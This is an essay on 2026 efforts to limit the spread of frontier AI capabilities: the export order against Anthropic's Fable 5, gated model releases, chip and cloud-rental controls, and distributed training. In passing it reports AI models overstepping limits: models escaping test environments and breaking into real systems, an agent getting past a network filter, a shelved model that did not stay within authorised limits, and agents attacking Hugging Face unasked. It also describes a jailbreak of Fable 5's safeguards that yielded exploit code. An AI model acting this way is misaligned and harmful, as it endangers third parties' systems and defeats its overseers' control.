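Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports an argument that Anthropic was too cautious, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The lack of a catastrophe may mean that this level of skill is less dangerous than Anthropic feared, but OpenAI's safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have needed more time to learn how to use the model. Defenders had also had a head start with Mythos Preview.

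The limited release delayed access by one to three months and kept the model's answers away from rivals who might have trained on them. Anthropic then changed the form of release instead of waiting for others to catch up. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it launched two products built on one new model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went to the public.

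### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an order to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed on sale.

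Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

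If those tests are right, the order did not delay access to the ability that prompted it, because other models already had that ability. Kimi K2.7 was the hardest of them to restrict. The US government could in principle have sent the same letter to OpenAI, but it had no such power over a Chinese developer.

Beyond the flaws in the report, the government may have worried that one successful bypass might lead to others, and the model underneath Fable 5 could do much more than its safeguards allowed. Anthropic replied that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, that testers had found no universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour), and that it had set its filters to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety. But it conceded that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. Someone who thought a universal jailbreak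 was close could reasonably have wanted the model withdrawn until Anthropic had investigated.

The disagreement is partly about how to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four things: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The first depends on whether weaker or rival models already provide the same help. A jailbreak that lets people do only what they can do elsewhere would score low, and restricting a model because of it would do very little to contain the capability.

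### Is access an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says their use for AI models and access to models is unprecedented. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

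The letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second provision is an odd basis for the order, which made no distinction between a Canadian programmer and a Russian intelligence officer.

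It is harder to say whether Anthropic was exporting anything, because customers of Fable 5 never receive the weights or the code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department took the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the government might answer that, because of distillation, selling access amounts to handing over the technology. The essay questions this argument by looking at how the regulations treat ordinary software. They restrict the release of source code, the form programmers write, to foreigners inside the United States. They don't count releasing object code, the form computers run, to the same people as an export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something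 like the source. Distillation is a similarly slow and imperfect way of recovering what the developer kept.

On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. The episode is limited as a guide for governments because it is unclear whether selling a model's answers counts as an export. If it doesn't, this law would let Commerce stop a developer from sending weights abroad but not from serving foreigners through an API, which is how nearly everyone uses a closed model.

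### How the order ended

On 26 June, Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. They had been using it to defend computer systems, so for two weeks the order had taken the model away from some of the people Anthropic's limited release was meant to help. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter with the government's help. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, and that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless programming work more often than before.

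According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look actively for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Over 18 days, the order changed how Anthropic releases models and led customers to use other models, with many trying open-weight ones while Fable 5 was unavailable. It did not delay public access to the skill described in Amazon's report. It might have delayed access to something more dangerous if an attacker was about to find a universal jailbreak, but there is no public evidence of one.

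### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna, from most to least capable) on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off. At the government's request, it first released them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the surest way to release the models widely within weeks, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

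CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions on the spot, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, described it as the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process.

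If OpenAI would otherwise have launched the models fully on 26 June, the request delayed public access by 13 days. During those days customers could still use GPT-5.5, and from 1 July they could use Fable 5 again. They lacked the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. OpenAI described this as a broad step up in cyber capability, but said Sol had not produced a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers without human help.

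The main effect was on how the model was released. A government agency tested the finished model more thoroughly before the public could use it, and OpenAI had more time to check whether its filters blocked too much ordinary work. The thirteen days were well within the 30 requested in the June executive order.

For four days at the end of June 2026, the US government was holding back the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI. This was the closest thing that year to a control on the leading American developers together. Four days was far too little time for a rival to build anything in response.

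### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a week after GPT-5.6 launched and 34 days after the order against Anthropic. The Wire China (2026) reports that this open-weight model has 2.8 trillion parameters and that within a day it replaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for front-end web development. No Chinese model had led that ranking before.

Moonshot must have started training Kimi K3 before the June order, and would probably have released it at about the same time if Washington had done nothing. The release is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that holding back American models achieves little, but it does show what competition those models would have faced under a longer restriction.

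Whether holding back one developer could contain a capability depended on the skill. In website programming, a ban on Fable 5 that lasted into the second half of July would have sent customers to Kimi K3, a Chinese model of similar quality. Kimi K3 was not yet a substitute for cyberattacks. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 and well below the 22 that Mythos Preview had reached in April. A government that cared only about cyberattacks could therefore still have contained some cyberattack capability by continuing the ban after 16 July, but the ban would also have driven away website programming business.

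US agencies have accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 partly on data from Fable 5. The public could use Fable 5 from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, which leaves about 18 days before Kimi K3's release. Moonshot could have collected many answers in that time and used them in the last stage of training, but it is unlikely to have based the whole model on them. If the accusation is true, the order interrupted the copying for 19 days, a benefit nobody mentioned when the government imposed it. There is no sign that the order delayed Kimi K3's release, and Moonshot could have used other American models while Fable 5 was unavailable.

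### OpenAI's pauses and the missing GPT-6.1

The developers themselves imposed the next restrictions, after models from several companies had escaped their test environments over the summer and in some cases broken into real computer systems.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Later that month, an agent got past a network filter during a training run, and OpenAI said it would halt other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal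 safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Other developers continued to release models.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, at first with restricted access |
| 4 November | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, with open weights |
| By early December | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |
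| By early December | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra |

Nothing in this list suggests that a rival waited for OpenAI. The list isn't evidence that anyone sped up either, because most of these models must have been in training before the September pause. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached the level of Fable 5.1 when it was released, so a Chinese developer kept up with the American frontier during the months when OpenAI was holding back. Anthropic's models stayed on sale despite OpenAI's restraint, so Moonshot could measure its own models against them and perhaps learn from them.

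OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because of how it behaved, not to keep a skill out of general reach. A model that exceeds its authority can do harm even when an honest customer uses it, and shelving GPT-6.1 prevented that harm regardless of what rivals were selling. By early December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, an AI newsletter, called the latest frontier model. The reviewer found it intelligent but in many ways less useful than before, and continued to use Claude Opus 5.5 for most work.

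OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 therefore left its customers without one model for perhaps two months, and anyone who needed the best available system could get it from Anthropic. The more important test of the decision is whether GPT-6.2 behaves better than GPT-6.1 would have, but outsiders can't check this without access to GPT-6.1.

### Anthropic's delay in training

On 30 November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to the company's next flagship model in the second part of an essay that argues for slowing the leading developers. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic had postponed the model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay,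 and that the company wanted a higher standard of safety before training a model of that generation.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model. The passages it quotes suggest that Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models because its misuse filters were not good enough, and at the same time had limited its own staff's use of another while it improved monitoring. The delay to pretraining seems to be a further step.

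These steps affect containment differently, because only a finished model has weights to steal, and the company's staff may already be using it to speed up their research. Anthropic used the delay to move dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It also began training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, which should make their weights harder to steal.

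Smaller research projects continued during the pause, and Amodei acknowledged that they would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. A company might postpone a training run for several reasons and announce the one that makes it look best, although Anthropic also said it would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January.

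The delay is too recent to have visibly affected what anyone can buy. If it postpones the release of the next Claude by the full six weeks and open-weight developers continue at the same pace, Anthropic would lose almost half of a three-month lead over them, or about a sixth of an eight-month lead. The delay may not change when the world first has a next-generation model if Google or OpenAI builds one before Anthropic does.

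OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing that developers limit how far a superintelligence can exceed human ability, and raise the limit only as safety methods improve. UA.News describes this as a proposal for the industry but doesn't say how anyone would enforce it. Amodei told Johnson's readers he hoped Anthropic would show that responsible practices were possible and use "market-like forces" to spread them. On that view, the six weeks matter less than whether a competitor copies them. By early December, no competitor was known to have postponed a training run in response.

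### The dispute with the Department of Defense

The year's first restriction came in February, when the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a danger to its systems. The designation followed a disagreement about using AI for mass surveillance and for weapons that act without human control, and had nothing to do with how widely a capability should spread.

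Claude remained on sale to everyone else, and the designation did not end Anthropic's dealings with the government. The company worked with national security agencies in the spring on what became the June executive order. When Commerce relaxed its own order on 26 June, government agencies were among those that could use Mythos 5, according to a Semafor report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

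It is unclear how much of Claude's military work passed to other suppliers. But the department needed only a model that was good enough for each task and came without the conditions it disliked, and OpenAI and Google both had models close to Anthropic's in general ability. A developer that refuses a particular use can prevent it only if every other capable supplier also refuses, so the department most likely responded to the dispute by changing suppliers.

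The dispute also makes the June order harder to interpret. Just Security reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of it. If so, the order is weak evidence of how officials would treat a dangerous model from a company they were on good terms with. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against that suspicion, since it slowed the release of a competitor's model on similar grounds. But OpenAI could plan for its request and preview, while Anthropic received an order on a Friday afternoon, three days after its launch.

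## What happened when governments restricted chips and cloud access

An order against Anthropic doesn't slow Moonshot AI, but both companies need advanced chips to train their models. The US government has tried to limit the chips Chinese developers can buy since October 2022, and the chips they can rent since November 2026. Such limits affect every developer in a country, including any whose best model is still secret. They are also less targeted than an order against one model, because the same chips can train both dangerous and harmless models.

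### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than model weights, which a thief can copy, or training methods, which researchers can take to a new employer. Sellers can count chips, customs officers can inspect shipments, and a data centre with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. Production also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the best ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

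Chips also go out of date, so a developer that can't replace them falls behind rivals who buy each new generation. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the US export rules, compares chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations a second × length in bits of the numbers used

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The newer B300 has a TPP of about 54,000.

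### The US rules from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022, BIS began requiring licences to send China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rule covered chips that could both calculate fast and exchange data quickly with each other. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly. The company sold it legally in China for several months in 2023.

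BIS closed that gap in October 2023. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) sets out the revised thresholds. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 also needed one if they packed enough performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to do the work of a large one. BIS had also seen Chinese organisations get chips through third countries, so it extended the requirement to more destinations and to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP just under 2,400, for the Chinese market.

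The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere, with an exception for 18 allies. Most other countries would have faced a cap on imports, and the most sensitive ones would normally have received no chips. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes another exception for small buyers, who could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

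The same rule restricted the export of model weights. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS would normally have refused the licence unless the export was to one of the allies. The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to US rules.

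The rule covered every closed model above the threshold, so it was much broader than controlling one developer. But it only governed where the weights could go, so a customer in a country that couldn't receive them could still have used the model through an API. Developers could also publish their weights without a licence, so the rule did nothing to contain a capability once an open-weight model had it.

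The Diffusion Rule never had a chance to work because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that a year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its restriction on weights, in November 2026.

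### Sales to China reopen, then stop

The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025. In August it agreed to let Nvidia sell to China again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December it went further and agreed to allow the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. From January 2026, BIS considered applications case by case, with several conditions:

- Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers.
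- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely, and applicants had to give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places.

The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But the Chinese government wanted its companies to use Chinese chips and held back imports. By November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned the equivalent of roughly a million H100s at the end of 2025. By that estimate, the chips in Hong Kong would have added about 60 per cent to their stock.

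Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. For much of 2026, then, both Beijing and Washington limited China's legal supply of chips, which makes it harder to measure what the American rules achieved that year.

### Renting a chip instead of buying one

Chinese companies that couldn't buy a chip could rent one in another country. For years BIS treated this like cloud software and did not count it as an export. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for advanced chips then fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where companies built data centres and sold computing power to Chinese customers.

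Some of these customers were large. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia, usually in data centres owned by non-Chinese companies. ByteDance also rented from American firms, and in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis called it a top customer of Oracle and Google.

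In a smaller case, renting chips closely resembled buying them. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a contract worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal overlaps with the scheme Heim and colleagues suggested. It would have shown the government who was renting, but it would not have covered an independent Indonesian company with its own chips. The department is not known to have issued a final rule.

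Congress then tried to give BIS power over the cloud rental of chips itself. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not voted on it when BIS acted on its own.

Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s or 223 B300s. INF Tech's chips would have totalled almost seven times this threshold. The rule also covers operators that already have the chips. Those already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

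Suppliers must find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre can't or won't show who is using its chips, BIS will presume the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the purpose, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations.

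The threshold is low for training a model but high for running one. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. In 12 days they could do as much computing as it took to train GPT-3, but they would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who only wants to run a downloaded model would stay well below the threshold.

The rule still has two weaknesses. It leaves out data centres inside the United States, which the 2024 proposal would have covered, because chips there have not been exported. Its legal basis is also doubtful. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule without that law. The order against Fable 5 also left unsettled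 whether remote use counts as an export.

BIS says part of the prohibition already applied under the October 2023 rule, which it interprets as forbidding the supply of chips to a data centre where a Chinese user accounted for more than half the computing. Before the new rule appeared, Nvidia had begun to refuse buyers who rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

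Congress is likely to add to these restrictions. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that leaders of both chambers had agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification proposal (January 2024) | American clouds verify foreign customers and report some training | No final rule known |
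| Remote Access Security Act | Gives BIS power over remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House, not by the Senate |
| BIS rule on remote access | Requires licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies above 12 million TPP | In force since 19 November; open for comment until January |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; limits renting abroad | In the defence bill, awaiting a vote |
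| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track advanced chips sent abroad | In the defence bill, awaiting a vote |
| Match Act | Restricts chipmaking equipment further, after talks with allies | In the defence bill, awaiting a vote |

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200 and B300.

The first visible effect of the new rule came within days, when Moonshot AI abandoned a $150 million contract to rent B300 chips in Indonesia from 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). Moonshot had reportedly agreed to pay about half in advance, compared with the usual 15 per cent.

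The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in sales the following year. At about $43,000 a chip, the price in INF Tech's contract, that is roughly 1.0 to 1.4 million chips, more than Chinese companies owned in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Not all of those chips would have served Chinese customers, since the rule also slows other sales in the six countries. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects no loss of total revenue because it has other buyers waiting. If so, the rule will widen the gap in compute between Chinese developers and their competitors, who will get chips that the Chinese developers would have used.

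### What Chinese developers have trained on

DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and Moonshot AI says it trained Kimi K2 on H800s too. Both companies could have bought those chips legally before October 2023. V3's final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A Chinese company that rented as many H100s as it now can at one site abroad without triggering the rule would get that many hours in about five months, so the threshold would slow the training of a model like V3 but not prevent it.

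There is less agreement about newer models. In November 2025, people familiar with DeepSeek told the Financial Times that it trained in China on Nvidia chips bought before the bans. US officials and news reports have since claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI used Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study of the published weights of leading Chinese models, which found numerical patterns suggesting that the models were trained on Blackwells. Such patterns can identify the type of chip but not its location, so they might not distinguish a developer that rented Blackwells in Malaysia from one that smuggled them into Shanghai.

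Smuggling certainly happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He denied that Nvidia had ever knowingly diverted chips. He said Nvidia sells to computer makers, which sell to data centres and clouds, and that the chips go missing somewhere among its customers' customers.

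Senators pressed Huang about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and about his personal relationship with one of its former executives. According to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in data centres in China. Huang replied that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any, though Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating.

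Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling exists, because it was against his interest, but it doesn't show how many chips reached China. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, cites reports of at least eight networks with deals of more than $100 million each. At INF Tech's price, $800 million would buy about 18,000 chips. That is enough to train a large model, but few compared with the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies own. The true total could be much higher, since the reports cover only the networks that investigators have found.

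Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Did the controls work?

Supporters of the controls believe the restrictions have kept Chinese developers short of compute and therefore behind. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, says the main limit on Chinese AI is the supply of advanced chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the extra power for AI without the chips. Qian adds that the shortage makes it harder to recruit researchers from American laboratories, who would have less freedom to try new ideas. Moonshot's large advance payment suggests that it was desperate for chips, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule "sets everyone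 back in China".

Critics argue that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, domestic chips and open release. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed China down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025), though he had an obvious interest in selling there. A former congressman, writing in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), compares the controls with a law he voted for in 1998 that restricted exports of American satellites. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

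The Economist article in the Hindustan Times partly supports the claim about efficiency, since it says Chinese developers are interested in models that run cheaply partly because they have difficulty getting compute. A shortage of chips may also encourage open release, because a developer that can't serve the whole world from its own machines can publish the weights and let other companies run the model on their clouds. But Meta, which had plenty of chips, published weights too, so a shortage can't be the only reason.

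Both sides could be partly right, because better methods can partly make up for missing chips. If the controls cut a developer's physical compute to a quarter, the developer has to become four times as efficient as it would otherwise have been to make up the loss. That is a large gain to expect from scarcity alone. Any methods it publishes also help its American rivals, which have more chips to use them on. Mertens and colleagues found that DeepSeek had the smallest efficiency advantage of any major developer. Their figures are uncertain and end in March 2025, but they contain no evidence that scarcity had made DeepSeek unusually efficient at training.

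Efficiency matters more for containment than for the race between the two countries. A Chinese developer that remains months behind can still publish a model that is cheap to run, which gives more people access to an older capability. The controls may therefore have lengthened the lag at the frontier while speeding up the spread of capabilities that Chinese developers had already matched.

The argument about domestic chips is hard to assess because China's government turned away the H200s that the US was willing to sell, and some of Huawei's growth in 2026 must be due to that decision. Critics can answer that China would have been less anxious for independence if the US hadn't cut off its supply first. For now, Chinese companies use domestic chips mainly to run models and prefer Nvidia's for training. Even this helps them train, since running models on Huawei chips frees Nvidia chips.

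### Data that would settle the argument

The most useful figure would be each Chinese developer's total compute in each year, including rented and smuggled chips. If developers with more compute released better models sooner, chips are probably the main limit. Researchers could also measure how much compute Chinese developers needed to reach the same benchmark score before and after each rule, and compare the change with that of a company that faced no restrictions, such as Mistral in France. If scarcity produces efficiency, the compute needed should have fallen faster for the Chinese developers than for Mistral. To learn what drove demand for domestic chips, researchers could check whether Huawei's orders rose after American restrictions or after Beijing's own limits on imports.

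The rule on renting chips is a better experiment than most because it affects some Chinese developers more than others. ByteDance trains abroad and has reportedly banned distillation, so the rule would hurt it more than American developers' new defences against distillation would. DeepSeek reportedly trains at home and has repeatedly been accused of distillation, so the defences would hurt it more. If ByteDance's models fall further behind during 2027 and DeepSeek's don't, the loss of rented chips is a likelier cause than the defences. The comparison would fail if DeepSeek has been secretly using Blackwells abroad, or if ByteDance quickly obtains licences or moves its training to the United States.

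### Training across scattered computers

Export controls and cloud rules both rely on training being concentrated in a few large data centres. A developer that could train a frontier model on many small groups of chips would be much harder to find.

Communication between the chips is the main obstacle. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different text, and then the groups share their corrections to the weights before the next step. For a model with 10 billion weights, at four bytes per correction, that is 40 gigabytes per step. An internet connection of one gigabit a second would take more than five minutes to send it. Links inside a data centre are hundreds of times faster.

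Researchers have reduced this traffic by letting each group train alone for many steps before sharing the accumulated change. In late 2024, the American start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. The groups shared their changes once every 100 steps and used one byte per weight instead of four, which cut the traffic 400-fold. In March 2026, Covenant AI reported that it had trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using machines whose owners joined over the internet.

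| Model | Weights × tokens | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion × 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | One fifth |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion × 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1.5 times |

These are among the largest known runs of this kind. They show that volunteers no longer need their chips in one data centre to match the compute used to train GPT-3, an amount EleutherAI could not reach in 2022. But frontier models now probably take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, over 200 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, so scattered volunteers are not close to training one.

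Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread out. Machines in different places can each attempt problems and send back only the successful answers, so they don't need to share corrections after every step. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute fell from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026, as reinforcement learning and other post-training took a larger share. If other developers do the same, less of their work will need tens of thousands of chips in one place.

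A well-funded company could also rent computing power in a few dozen data centres and connect them. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, 39 sites with 757 H100s each could together perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, ignoring time lost to communication. The BIS rule accounts for this by adding together the computing at data centres that share a workload, even if only the internet connects them. Enforcing this would still depend on operators sharing their records, because each would see only a customer whose use was below the threshold.

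## Expert scenarios: what rivals would do if the leaders slowed down

Chip controls slow Chinese developers but not American ones. In 2026 the heads of several American AI companies said that American developers should slow down too. No leading developer has held back long enough to show how its rivals would respond, so analysts have to rely on estimates of how far behind the rivals are and how much of their progress they owe to the leaders.

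### Slowing down by no more than the lead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was that in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

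He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Such an agreement would need an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with China.

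Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. Amodei did not propose that Anthropic slow down alone, and he thought even the democracies together could slow down only so far. In a passage Qian quotes, he wrote that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian states, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if the slowdown exceeded that lead. He therefore wanted to keep the lead as large as possible through chip controls and measures against theft and distillation.

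He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their models safer. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* describes an earlier interview in which he proposed using export controls to keep a two-year lead over China and spending part of it on safety. Most measurements now put the lead at well under a year. If they are right, and the democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, the democracies cannot gain even one extra year without China's cooperation.

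### China's lag with and without American help

A 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that the measured lead understates how much room there is to slow down. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not quickly imitate US advances.

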